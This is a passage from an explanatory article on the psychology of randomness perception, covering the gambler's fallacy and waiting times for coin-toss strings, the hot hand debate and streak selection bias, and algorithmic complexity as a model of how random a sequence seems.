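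Some other strings overlap with themselves, but less. HTHT can overlap with a second copy by two tosses, because it begins and ends with HT, and HHTH can overlap by one. The average wait for a string is the sum of 2^k over every length k at which its first k tosses match its last k, including the full length. HHHH gives 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 tosses, while HHHT gives only 16.

| String | Average wait (tosses) | Chance of appearing in 20 tosses | Average number of copies in 20 tosses |
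|---|---|---|---|
| HHHH | 30 | 0.48 | 1.06 |
| HTHT | 20 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| HHTH | 18 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| HHHT | 16 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| HHTT | 16 | 0.75 | 1.06 |

None of this makes a tail more likely after three heads. HHHH and HHHT both begin with HHH, and the toss after the first HHH determines which string appears first, so each comes first half the time.

### A short memory and a finite sequence

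Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, used these facts to argue that people's apparent errors about chance reflect what they have seen. Nobody has seen an infinite series of coin tosses, and people can keep only a few recent outcomes in mind. Hahn and Warren therefore describe experience as a short window that moves along a longer but finite sequence, one outcome at a time. If the window holds four tosses and the sequence has 20, a person will see HHHT in about three-quarters of such sequences and HHHH in less than half, and could reasonably conclude that HHHH is rarer.

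The explanation depends on all these conditions. The difference between the two strings disappears if the sequence is only four tosses long. It also disappears in a very long sequence, because both strings are then almost certain to appear. It disappears too if people divide what they see into separate blocks of four, because copies of a string in different blocks cannot overlap. In five separate blocks of four tosses, each string has a 28% chance of appearing at least once.

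Limited experience may also make it hard to tell whether a source's outcomes are independent. The reasoning behind the gambler's fallacy is correct for someone who draws balls from an urn without putting them back. If an urn holds 10 red and 10 blue balls and the first four draws are red, 10 of the remaining 16 balls are blue, so the chance of blue on the next draw is 62.5%. Farmer and colleagues report simulations of 20 draws from urns of various sizes, with and without replacement. The chance of seeing four reds in a row, or three reds and then a blue, was almost the same in every case. People who only watch the results could therefore easily confuse the two kinds of source.

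Hahn and Warren illustrated their argument with a game in which a player bets a dollar at even odds that a chosen string will appear at least once in the next 20 tosses. A bet on HHHT gains 49 cents on average, and a bet on HHHH loses 4 cents. HHHT is therefore the better bet, even though preferring it looks like the gambler's fallacy.

Sun, Tweney and Wang (2010) criticised this argument for not taking the context of the game into account. Hahn and Warren (2010), in *Why three heads are a better bet than four*, replied by running the game as they had first described it and showing that the strategy wins. The probabilities in the table confirm that they were right about the game, but gamblers usually face a different bet. The player in the game chooses a string before the first toss, while a gambler who has just seen three heads is betting on one toss, which is equally likely to complete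 HHHH or HHHT. The argument can explain why people come to think of HHHH as rare, but it is still wrong to conclude that a tail is due.

### Learning from real coin tosses

If the bias comes from limited experience, more experience should reduce it, and the form of that experience should matter. Farmer and colleagues tested this on 118 students and staff at the University of Manchester. The participants made up 200 coin tosses and rated how likely a fair coin was to have produced various sequences of 21 tosses. They then watched 200 real tosses and repeated both tasks. Everyone saw the same tosses in the same order. The three groups differed only in whether they saw them in 2 blocks of 100, 20 blocks of 10 or 40 blocks of 5, with a pause of about a second between blocks.

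Before watching the real tosses, participants produced about twice as many runs of three followed by a change (HHHT or TTTH) as runs of four (HHHH or TTTT). A fair coin produces equal numbers on average. In the group that saw blocks of 100, the ratio of runs of four to runs of three with a change rose by 0.35, to 0.77. In the group that saw blocks of 5, it rose by only 0.05, to 0.45. Participants' alternation rates and the alternation rate they judged most random both fell towards 0.5 in the groups that saw blocks of 100 and 10. Neither changed significantly in the group that saw blocks of 5.

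It is striking that people learned from passively watching 200 tosses, because participants in earlier studies, such as Neuringer's, had learned from feedback. The effect of block length is harder to explain by a fixed belief about what randomness looks like, but the waiting times alone don't predict it. In a block of 100 tosses, HHHH and HHHT are both almost certain to appear (97% and over 99.9%). In a block of 10, the chances are 25% and 41%, and in a block of 5 they are 9% and 12.5%. The two strings therefore differ more in blocks of 10 than in blocks of 5, yet the participants who saw blocks of 10 improved and those who saw blocks of 5 did not.

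Farmer and colleagues suggest that blocks of 5 may have taught participants nothing new because such blocks resemble people's everyday experience of coins. A simpler possibility is that these participants saw too few long runs to learn that they are normal. A run of four can start at 194 positions in two blocks of 100, at 140 in 20 blocks of 10, and at only 80 in 40 blocks of 5. A run of six cannot occur within a block of 5.

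Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, asked how biased people's sequences are when measured the way the account suggests. Twelve students watched 600 random digits, all 1s and 0s, in blocks of 20, and then produced 600 of their own. A fair source averages 1.06 copies of each four-digit string per block, but the students averaged only about 0.7 copies of an unbroken run such as 0000, which is a clear bias. When the researchers instead counted the share of blocks in which each string appeared at least once, the students' results closely followed those of a fair source, with a correlation of 0.971 across the 16 strings.

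The two measures differ because a fair source occasionally produces many overlapping copies of 0000 in a single block. Such blocks raise the average considerably, and people rarely produce them. Warren and colleagues compare this to a country where a few very high incomes raise the average far above what most people earn. They think the median is a better guide to what a person can expect to see. In 20 tosses, the median number of copies is zero for HHHH and one for HHHT. But someone who believes in the gambler's fallacy would avoid very long runs, so a measure that gives little weight to those runs also gives little weight to the bias.

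A second experiment, with 72 people, compared sequences made before and after watching a random source. Warren and colleagues described the results with a model in which each outcome depends only on the previous three. The next outcome is random unless all three are the same, in which case the run ends with a fixed probability. For a fair coin this probability is 0.5. The value that best matched participants' sequences was 0.76 or 0.77 before they watched the random source, and between 0.61 and 0.63 afterwards.

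The model imitates people with only a small change to a fair process. It also measures the gambler's fallacy fairly directly, since people ended a run of three about three times out of four. The researchers accept that human judgments are biased compared with an ideal system, but argue that the bias results naturally from limits on memory and attention, and that calling it merely a failing is misleading. However, the model assumes the tendency to end runs and does not derive the figure of 0.76 from what people have seen.

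### Judging which strings will appear

Reimers and colleagues tested the account more directly by asking questions for which the waiting-time arithmetic gives the right answer. In their first experiment, 149 people recruited online estimated the probability that a given string would appear at least once in a longer series of tosses. The series had 20 tosses for strings of four, 30 for five and 40 for six. Participants judged every possible string of each length, but only one from each pair that differed by swapping heads and tails.

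Participants gave HHHH the lowest rating among strings of four, as Hahn and Warren's account predicts. Otherwise their ratings had little to do with the true probabilities. They rated HHHT lower than HHTH, although HHHT is more likely to appear. They also rated HHTT much higher than HHHT, although the two are equally likely, and this difference was larger than the one between HHHT and HHHH.

Three properties of the strings predicted the ratings much better: how close the string was to equal numbers of heads and tails, its alternation rate, and a measure of its complexity. Together they accounted for 97.7% of the variation in average ratings for strings of four. For strings of five, the first two alone accounted for 94%. All three are versions of representativeness, and Reimers and colleagues could test them against a rival because they gave each a number. This partly answers the complaint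 that representativeness is too vague, at least for coin tosses. The task also gave no reference figure like the 72 families, so the explanation based on conversation does not apply to it.

In the second experiment, 151 people chose, for each of 120 pairs of five-toss strings, the one they thought more likely to appear in 20 tosses, and earned a cent if it did. In the third, each participant saw one pair and chose the string they thought would come up first if someone kept tossing a coin. Of 3,123 people, 51.5% chose the string that came up first in a simulation, which is not significantly better than guessing. In both experiments, the same three properties predicted people's choices. A string's true probability of appearing in a series of tosses helped to predict choices only when one of the strings in the pair was HHHHH or TTTTT.

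Hahn and Warren had expected people to notice only large differences in probability, and the largest by far is between unbroken runs and all other strings. They also expected perfect alternations to seem less likely than the remaining strings. But participants rated HHHHHT as much less likely than HTHTHT, the opposite of that prediction. Reimers and colleagues, whose participants saw each string complete, add that an account based on experience may work better when people see outcomes one at a time, as they did in the studies by Farmer and Warren.

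The experiments therefore count against the idea that people rely on an accurate memory of how often strings appear. People may still have learned from experience that long unbroken runs are rare, and developed a rough sense of balance and irregularity from this. This explanation is harder to test because it makes few predictions that differ from those of representativeness.

### Bets on the next toss

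Farmer and colleagues ended their experiment by asking about the gambler's fallacy. Asked how they would bet on a fair coin after five heads, 80% of participants said tails, but three-quarters of these people also said that heads and tails were equally likely. Only 27 of the 118 participants said tails was more likely, and the sequences they had invented alternated no more than other people's. When asked, 87% said they found it counterintuitive that a run of heads does not make a tail more likely.

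A bet on tails is therefore poor evidence that someone believes tails is more likely. Both bets win half the time, so a person who knows this can follow the feeling that a tail is due without lowering their chance of winning. The participants answered after watching 200 real tosses, which may have made some of them more careful. The 27 who thought tails more likely were wrong, whatever experience had led them to think so, because a fair coin lands heads half the time even after five heads.

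## The hot hand: when a streak is more than chance

Unlike the gambler, who expects a streak to end, basketball fans think a player who has made several shots in a row is more likely to make the next one. They say the player has a hot hand, which means a higher chance of success after a run of successes. A coin can't have a hot hand because its tosses are independent, but a player might gain confidence or settle into a rhythm, so shooting records are needed to show whether the fans are right.

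### The 1985 study

The psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky published the best-known test in 1985. They first surveyed 100 fans, all students at Cornell and Stanford, and 91% thought that a player has a better chance of scoring after making the last two or three shots than after missing them. On average, the fans estimated that a player who makes half of all shots would make 61% just after a hit and 42% just after a miss. They expected a smaller effect in free throws, the unguarded shots that a player takes after a foul. They estimated that a player who makes 70% of free throws would make 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss.

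The psychologists then looked for the effect in professional games. Nine players on the Philadelphia 76ers made 46% of their shots after three hits in a row and 56% after three misses, the reverse of what the fans expected. Nine Boston Celtics players made their second free throw about 75% of the time, whether they had made or missed the first.

A hot hand is hard to detect in games, because opponents guard a successful shooter more closely and the shooter may attempt harder shots. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell's men's and women's teams. Most players took 100 shots from a distance where they were expected to make about half, and changed position after every shot. On average, they made 49% of the shots that followed three hits in a row and 45% of those that followed three misses. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

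Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that the belief in the hot hand was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They attributed it to representativeness. Fans expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, so an ordinary run of hits looks to them like evidence of a special state. More experience would not correct the belief, because fans would misread the runs in each new game too. Professionals such as the Celtics coach Red Auerbach were unimpressed. According to The Conversation, he responded: "Who is this guy? So he makes a study. I couldn't care less." Most researchers nevertheless accepted the result for about thirty years, and it became a standard example of human irrationality.

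### Why the average falls below one half

The Cornell comparison wrongly assumed that a player with a constant chance of success would, on average, have the same success rate after three hits as after three misses. The economists Miller and Sanjurjo proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018) that in a finite series of independent trials, the proportion of successes among the trials that follow a run of successes is, on average, lower than the true chance of success. They call this streak selection bias.

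Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show it. Suppose someone tosses a coin three times, notes the outcome of each toss that immediately follows a head, and calculates the proportion of these outcomes that are heads.

| Sequence | Outcomes right after a head | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
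| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six of the eight sequences give a proportion, and all six are equally likely. The expected proportion is therefore

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

or about 42%. The coin is still fair. The middle column contains eight outcomes, four heads and four tails, so anyone who pooled them would get exactly one half. But the four tails are spread over four sequences, while two of the four heads are in HHH, which counts only once in the average. Heads that follow heads come in clusters, which is also why HHHH takes longer to appear than HHHT.

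Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose a researcher picks at random one of the tosses that came right after a head, and it turns out to be the second toss. If that toss was a tail, it was the only one available. If it was a head, the third toss also followed a head, and the researcher would have picked the second only half the time. A tail is therefore twice as likely as a head, and the chance of a head is 1/3. If the researcher picks the third toss, the chance is 1/2, because the result of that toss doesn't affect which tosses were available. The researcher is equally likely to pick either toss, so the overall chance of a head is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

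The bias gets smaller as the series gets longer, and larger as the run gets longer. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads is 49.5% after one head, about 46% after three and 35% after five. After a run of misses, the bias makes the success rate look too high instead. The two errors add up when a researcher subtracts one rate from the other. A player who took 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of success, would on average appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses.

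The same bias can mislead a gambler. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a lottery ticket that costs $5. The seller tosses a coin four times and notes each outcome that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of these are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or if no toss follows a head, the seller starts again. The ticket is worth only $4, although the game looks fair, because only four of the ten sequences that settle it win (HHHH, HHHT, THHH and TTHH). Similarly, someone who averaged such proportions over many short sessions of roulette would find that red seems to follow red less often than black does. Miller and Sanjurjo suggest in other work that this may help the gambler's fallacy persist.

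### The shooting data after the correction

The Cornell players shot slightly better after three hits than after three misses, when players with a constant chance of success would have appeared to shoot worse. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated the expected bias for each player from the player's success rate and number of shots. Correcting for it raised the average difference from 3 to 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. The gap between the best and the median three-point shooter in professional basketball in the 2015–16 season was 12 points. Of the 26 Cornell players, 25 made three shots in a row at least once, and after the correction 19 of those 25 did better after three hits than after three misses.

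A permutation test confirmed the result. The test shuffles each player's hits and misses into other orders and checks how often a shuffled series gives a difference at least as large as the real one. It doesn't need a correction because the shuffled series have the same bias as the original.

Other shooting experiments point the same way. Miller and Sanjurjo give these corrected differences between success rates after three hits and after three misses:

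| Shooters | Shots per player | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic players | 40 | +18 |
| Cornell players | 100 for most | +13 |
| 33 players in the professional three-point contest | at least 100 | +8 |
| 6 players in a 1979 study | 540 | +7 |
| 8 players in a 2014 study | more than 900 | +4 |

The Olympic players had a difference of −2 points before the correction, and the correction is 20 points for a series of only 40 shots. The estimates fall as the number of shots per player rises. This may not be a trend, because the players and tasks also differed, but it is a reason not to rely on the largest estimates.

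Miller and Sanjurjo argue that even these figures understate how much a hot player improves, because three hits in a row are weak evidence that someone is hot. Suppose that a player is hot a tenth of the time, makes 70% of shots then and 48% otherwise, and stays in one state for at least four shots. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the player is hot after three hits is only about 26%. The player therefore makes about 53.6% of shots after three hits and 48.5% after three misses, a difference of about 5 percentage points, even though being hot raises the success rate by 22.

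Such a difference is hard to detect. In the whole Cornell experiment, only 313 shots followed three hits and 400 followed three misses. The standard error was 4.7 points, so a real effect of 5 points would usually look like chance. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) analyzed the power of these tests mathematically and concluded that four controlled experiments, including Cornell's, were too small to detect effects of a plausible size. They also allowed for the number of players tested, since among 26 players one or two will look streaky by chance. After this correction, only one Cornell player still stood out, having made 16 shots in a row immediately after missing 15 out of 18.

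This is a more cautious reading than Miller and Sanjurjo's. They found individually significant results for five players, when chance would produce about one, and took the excess as evidence of hot hands in the group. Ritzwoller and Romano asked which players could be identified as streaky with little risk of a false alarm, and found evidence against chance for only one. Both teams reject the idea that all shooting is like coin tossing, but the Cornell data are weak evidence about how common or how large the hot hand is.

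### The size of the effect and the size of the belief

Ritzwoller and Romano separate three questions that researchers had often treated as one: whether success makes further success more likely, by how much, and whether people overestimate the effect. Miller and Sanjurjo's correction changes the answer to the first. Even if fans are right that players get hot, they could be badly wrong about how much a streak raises the chance of another success.

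Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, accepts the correction but argues that the 1985 study still shows overestimation. His clearest evidence comes from pairs of free throws, which streak selection bias cannot affect because only one shot follows the first. The fans expected an 8-percentage-point difference between second shots after a hit and after a miss, while later studies with much more data mostly find a difference of 0 to 2 points. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) reports a slightly higher estimate of 2 to 3 points from Jeremy Arkes's 2010 study of a whole professional season. Arkes had to adjust for skill, because good shooters are more likely to make both shots, which would make a hot hand appear even if no individual had one.

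Miller and Sanjurjo object that free throws are a poor test, since fans do not usually call one successful free throw a hot hand. Simonsohn replies that this makes the test stronger, because people expected an effect where they had little reason to. Fans' estimates for ordinary shots also look too high. They expected a 19-percentage-point difference after one hit or miss, while the corrected difference at Cornell was 5.4 points even after two.

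Simonsohn's other evidence comes from bets. The Cornell players predicted each of their own shots for money. The result of the previous shot had a correlation of 0.40 with their prediction for the next shot, but only 0.05 with whether the next shot went in. In the study of Olympic players, these correlations were 0.45 and 0.06. To show how extreme such expectations are, Simonsohn simulated an impossible player who shoots as badly as the league's worst shooter after a miss and as well as its best after three hits. Even this player's successive shots had a correlation of only 0.17.

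The bets are harder to interpret than the free throws. Someone who always bets on the likelier outcome would switch from "miss" to "hit" if the chance of a hit rose from 49.9% to 50.1%, so a tiny change in belief can produce a large change in bets. Simonsohn answers that people rarely bet so mechanically, and that the pattern also appeared in players whose success rates were far from 50%. Miller and Sanjurjo still regard the bets as "only minimally informative" about the probabilities the players had in mind.

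There is also evidence that players can recognise a hot hand. The 1985 paper reported that bettors could not predict shots, but Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets and found that players shot about 7 percentage points better when a bettor had predicted a hit. Even good judgment can produce a low correlation between bets and outcomes. If a player spent half the time making 55% of shots and the other half making 45%, a bettor who always knew which state the player was in would have a correlation of only 0.10. In another experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much their shooting improved after three hits in a row. The rankings had a 0.60 correlation with the improvements in a test that the rankers had not seen.

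The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), concluded that two of the three main findings from 1985 still held. Fans think the effect is much larger than it is, and people see a hot hand in completely random sequences. He rejected only the third finding, that there was no effect. The free-throw results support the finding about fans well, although they come from a situation where a hot hand is weakest.

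Recent work has not settled how large the effect is in games. Defenders react to successful shooters, and Miller and Sanjurjo note that the drop in success after several hits disappears when researchers account even partly for defence and shot location. Some researchers now build hot and cold states into their models as an assumption. *Longitudinal Bayesian networks for assessing team performance in the National Basketball Association* (2026) models each team as being in a hidden hot or cold state that can change between games. The model requires the success rate to be higher in the hot state, so it cannot test whether such states exist.

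### What it takes to show a bias

Researchers who call a belief biased are comparing it with an answer they take to be correct, and in this case that answer was wrong. The 1985 study compared the Cornell players with a coin, but relied on an incorrect idea of how coin tosses behave. Miller and Sanjurjo report that nearly all the researchers and students they asked shared this idea, including people who knew probability well. A short simulation of coin tosses, analysed in exactly the same way as the shots, would have exposed the mistake.

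The study also treated its failure to find an effect as evidence that there was none. An experiment that would usually miss a 5-point hot hand cannot show that people who believe in one are wrong. To show that believers exaggerate, researchers need to measure the belief and the effect in the same units. The fans' free-throw estimates allow this because they are percentages, which can be compared with actual success rates.

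Correcting the faulty argument for a bias does not prove the fans right. The bias may still exist, and people's answers still have to be checked against a better standard. Miller and Sanjurjo say that players and coaches may sometimes see a hot hand that isn't there, or respond too strongly to a real one.

### Streaks from players, reversals from roulette wheels

After a long run of reds, people often bet on black. If they simply expected chance to alternate too much, the run should instead make them suspect that the wheel was not random and would keep landing on red. Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer argued in 2004 that representativeness alone does not explain why people expect some runs to continue and others to end. They proposed that people have learned different patterns from different sources. Skilled performance often comes in streaks, as researchers have found in golf putting, darts,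 bowling and horseshoe pitching. Many natural events are more like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, where the gambler's reasoning is correct.

In one experiment, 32 students in London played 200 rounds on a computerised roulette wheel that was half red and half blue. In each round they predicted the colour, rated their confidence, and then saw the result. The longer a colour had continued, the less often they predicted it again, which is the gambler's fallacy. But after a run of correct predictions they became more confident that the next would be correct, as if they had a hot hand. Both reactions were mistaken, because the colours were random and so the wins and losses were random too, with the same 50% chance. The students reacted to the two sequences in opposite ways, apparently because one came from a machine and the other from their own performance.

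In a second experiment, 33 students in Israel saw sequences of 21 symbols and decided which of two sources had produced each one. The choices were a basketball player's shots or coin tosses, a football team's scoring or a roulette wheel, and a tennis player's serves or throws of a die. The students tended to attribute sequences with long runs to the athletes and sequences that often alternated to the chance devices. They leaned towards the athletes even when the alternation rate was 0.5, the average for a fair coin.

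The results fit the idea that people have a different expectation for each kind of source, and that they consider what might have produced a sequence as well as whether it looks random. They do not show where the expectations come from, because Ayton and Fischer did not measure what the students had seen before. People also think of sources other than athletes and chance devices. When Fischer and Savranevski later asked students to imagine origins for sequences, the answers fell into four categories, two of which were human performance and chance mechanisms.

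## Algorithmic complexity and the difficulty of encoding a sequence

If people judge a sequence by looking for a pattern in it, a theory of their judgments needs a way to measure pattern. Mathematicians use algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the sequence. They write K(x) for the algorithmic complexity of a sequence x. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate the idea with two programs much like these. One prints HHHHHHHH:

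```
repeat 8 times:
    write H
```

The other prints HTTHHTHT:

```
write H
write T
write T
write H
write H
write T
write H
write T
```

Changing the 8 in the loop to 8000 would make the program print 8,000 heads and add three characters to its length. The other program lists its sequence toss by toss, so it would need 8,000 lines for a patternless sequence of 8,000 tosses.

Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently developed algorithmic complexity in the 1960s. They defined a sequence as random if the shortest program that produces it is about as long as the sequence itself, with both lengths measured in bits and each toss counted as one bit. The simplest way to specify such a sequence is to copy it out. The definition applies to sequences, not to the processes that produce them.

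Most sequences are random in this sense, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2ⁿ sequences of *n* tosses, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand can therefore have a program that short.

### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol prints HTTHHTHT, and that sequence would then be simpler than HHHHHHHH. Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology*, explain why this makes little difference for long sequences. Suppose that the shortest program for a sequence is in language B. A programmer who uses language A can write a translator for B and put the B program after it. The complexity in A therefore exceeds the complexity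 in B by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every sequence. The same argument works in the other direction, so

|K in language A − K in language B| ≤ c

where c does not depend on the sequence. If c is 1,000 bits, it is only 0.1% of the complexity of a random sequence of a million tosses. But it is far larger than any difference between two sequences of eight tosses, and two languages may even disagree about which of the two is simpler. Psychologists mostly use sequences of between 5 and 50 items.

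File-compression programs give useful estimates of K for long sequences but not for short ones, because a compressed file includes extra information, such as headers, that takes up more room than a short sequence. Gauvrit and colleagues report that such programs give strings of one or two symbols a complexity above 40, and give 11111 a far lower complexity than 111.

### Two obstacles to a theory of the mind

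Even when everyone agrees on a programming language, no method can calculate K for every sequence. Running all programs in order of length until one prints the sequence does not work, because some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them. A short program that is still running might eventually print the sequence. Any program that prints the sequence sets an upper limit on K, but there may be a shorter one.

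K can also be low because of regularities that nobody sees. A million binary digits of π, written as heads and tails, have a very low complexity because a short program can calculate them. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *Probability, algorithmic complexity, and subjective randomness*, give a similar example in which each decimal digit of π becomes T if it is odd and H if it is even. The digits 3.14159265 become TTHTTTHHT, which looks patternless to anyone who doesn't know the rule. A theory of people's judgments therefore needs a measure limited to the patterns people can detect.

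### Trying to encode a sequence

Falk and Konold proposed in 1997 that how random a sequence seems depends on how hard people find it to encode, meaning to put into a shorter form that is easier to remember or pass on. In their account, people judging a sequence try to encode it, perhaps without noticing, and it seems random when they fail. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested in 1972 that "random-appearing sequences are those whose verbal description is longest", but they did not test the idea.

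Falk and Konold tested this idea by comparing how ratings of randomness and difficulty of encoding change with a sequence's alternation rate. They already knew that ratings of randomness peak at a rate above 0.5. If people could use every regularity, difficulty of encoding would peak at 0.5 and fall equally on both sides. For example, sequences with rates of 0.3 and 0.7 would be equally easy to encode, because both have a second-order entropy of 0.88 bits and are therefore equally predictable.

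In the first experiment, 97 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely it was that sequences of 21 symbols came from flipping a fair coin. Another 80 people memorised the same sequences. They viewed each one on a computer screen for as long as they chose, then hid it and typed it from memory. If they made a mistake, they studied it again, and the computer added up the viewing time. A third group of 136 people only estimated how hard each sequence would be to memorise. Randomness ratings, viewing times and estimated difficulty were all highest at alternation rates of 0.6 and 0.7. Another 19 people gave up on at least one sequence in the memory task, and the sequences they skipped most often had a rate of 0.7.

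In the second experiment, 80 students could copy sequences in pieces. They studied as much of a sequence as they wanted, hid it, typed what they remembered and went on to the rest. Falk and Konold combined the number of pieces and the viewing time into one score. In the third experiment, 118 people marked where they would divide sequences of 41 symbols to copy them, and rated the difficulty of each piece from 1 to 3. A separate group of 175 students rated the randomness of these longer sequences.

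| Measure of difficulty | Length | Correlation with randomness ratings | Correlation of entropy with the same ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to memorise | 21 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Estimated difficulty of memorising | 21 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Difficulty of copying in pieces | 21 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Difficulty of pieces marked for copying | 41 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

The memory results are the most surprising, because people had every reason to use any regularity that would help them. They took advantage of extra repetitions, but they found sequences with moderately frequent alternation harder to memorise than sequences with an alternation rate of 0.5. The pieces marked for copying in the third experiment were a partial exception, since their difficulty peaked at 0.5 but was still higher at 0.7 than at 0.3.

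The correlations are less impressive than they look. Each one compares ten averages, one for each alternation rate, which hides differences between people and between sequences with the same rate. Any two curves that rise to a peak near 0.65 and then fall will have a high correlation. The results also fit local representativeness, the idea that people expect every short stretch of a sequence to look balanced and irregular. Falk and Konold acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because balanced, irregular sequences are also the hardest to encode. Their explanation has the advantage that researchers can measure the difficulty of encoding without mentioning randomness. It is hard to see how researchers could ask people to judge representativeness without mentioning it.

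### The difficulty predictor

Falk and Konold also wanted to predict the difficulty of a sequence from the sequence alone. They used a score that Falk had devised in 1975 to account for her own ratings, and called it the difficulty predictor. It divides a sequence into runs and alternating stretches, and gives one point for each run and two for each alternating stretch. If a sequence can be divided in several ways, its score is the lowest total. HHTTHTHTH divides into the runs HH and TT and the alternating stretch HTHTH, so it scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. An alternating stretch gets two points because its repeating unit, such as HT, is twice as long as that of a run.

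The extra point gives the score a bias like people's. These two sequences of 21 tosses come from Falk and Konold's examples, with H and T in place of their symbols:

- HHHHHH TTT HH TTTTTTT HHH has an alternation rate of 0.2 and scores 5.
- HH THTHTHTH TTT HH THTHTH has a rate of 0.8 and scores 7.

Second-order entropy is 0.72 bits for alternation rates of both 0.2 and 0.8, but the average randomness ratings from three studies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.27 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.90 at 0.8. The difficulty predictor correlated 0.95 with the randomness ratings for both sequence lengths, and 0.99 with memorisation time. However, when people copied sequences or marked them for copying, they mostly used larger pieces that combined runs with alternating stretches, so the predictor does not describe how people do the task.

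The difficulty predictor also has flaws that could not show up in Falk and Konold's sequences. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that it does not account for length. HHTHT scores 3, and so does a sequence of 17 heads followed by THT, though the longer one seems much less random. It does not account for symmetry either. HTTHHTTH and HTTHTTTH both score 5, but people tend to treat symmetry as a sign that a sequence is not random. The predictor also overrates the difficulty of repeated blocks. Twenty tosses that repeat HHTT score 10, more than either of the sequences of 21 above, although almost anyone could memorise them at a glance. Second-order entropy does no better here, since all four pairs of neighbours are about equally common. Griffiths and Tenenbaum proved that the difficulty predictor is a special case of a Bayesian model, which can be extended to cover length and symmetry.

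Other researchers have tried to correct the entropy measure. *Modeling the Overalternating Bias with an Asymmetric Entropy Measure* proposes a version that is not symmetrical around 0.5.

### Descriptions of lottery tickets

Researchers can design a similar score for other material. *A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple compressor for lottery tickets with six numbers between 1 and 45. It records the gaps between successive numbers and gives the shortest codes to the smallest gaps. The ticket 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 takes 12 bits, and 7, 13, 20, 29, 36, 45 takes 43 bits. Real draws from six years of the Irish lottery averaged 30.9 bits.

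The researchers bought two tickets with randomly selected numbers and hid each among four that their compressor had generated. The generated tickets had descriptions of 15 to 29 bits, while the real ones had descriptions of 31 and 30 bits. The 130 students knew nothing about how the other tickets had been made, but 64% identified the first real ticket and 66% the second, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The shorter a ticket's description, the less likely the students thought it was to be real.

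The students did well because the other tickets were less random. If all five had come from random draws, no method could have been right more than 20% of the time. But the experiment shows that preferring random-looking numbers helps when some of the candidates come from a regular process.

### Looking for order and looking for randomness

If people call a sequence random only after failing to encode it, they should take longer to do so when the sequence is harder to encode. In a 1985 study by Diener and Thompson, people judging whether a sequence of 20 tosses came from a fair coin did take longer to say yes than no.

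In *Regular and random judgements are not two sides of the same coin*, Gronchi and Sloman (2021) showed 40 students pairs of eight-symbol sequences. They asked half of the students which sequence in each pair came from a random process and the other half which came from a regular one. The two groups made nearly opposite choices. When a sequence that scored 5 or 6 on the difficulty predictor appeared beside one that scored 1 or 2, the first group picked the higher-scoring sequence as random 89.5% of the time, and the second group picked the lower-scoring one as regular 88.1% of the time.

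The response times differed much more. Students looking for the regular sequence took longer when both sequences had high scores, while those looking for the random one answered quickly whatever the scores. Gronchi and Sloman suggest that people try to encode a sequence when they look for order, but compare it with a mental picture of randomness when they look for randomness. In that case Falk and Konold's account would explain only some judgments. The evidence is limited, since each group had only 20 students and eight symbols may be few enough to take in at a glance. With Diener and Thompson's longer sequences, people may have had to search for a pattern before they could answer.

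### Counting what small machines produce

Gauvrit, Zenil, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Fernando Soler-Toscano took a different approach and estimated algorithmic complexity itself for short sequences. They relied on a connection between complexity and probability. Suppose that coin tosses determine each bit of a program. A particular program of k bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the probability of getting a program that prints the sequence x is at least 2 to the power of −K(x). Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the true probability is never more than a constant factor above this. A sequence with a short program is therefore one that random programs often produce, and

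K(x) ≈ −log₂ (probability that a random program prints x)

Gauvrit and colleagues estimated this probability by counting the outputs of Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. With two symbols and five internal states, the table has ten entries, one for each combination of symbol and state. Each entry has 22 options. In 20 of them, the machine writes either symbol, moves left or right, and enters one of the five states. In the other two, it writes either symbol and stops. There are therefore 22¹⁰ such machines, or about 26.6 trillion.

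Many machines are mirror images of each other, so the researchers had to run only 4/11 of them, which took 18 days on a supercomputer. Turing showed that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop, so they abandoned any machine still running after 500 steps. In a trial with 12.3 billion machines, only 50 stopped between step 500 and step 5,000, which suggests that the limit excluded very few machines that would have stopped. The machines produced every string of up to 11 symbols and all but two of the 4,096 strings of 12.

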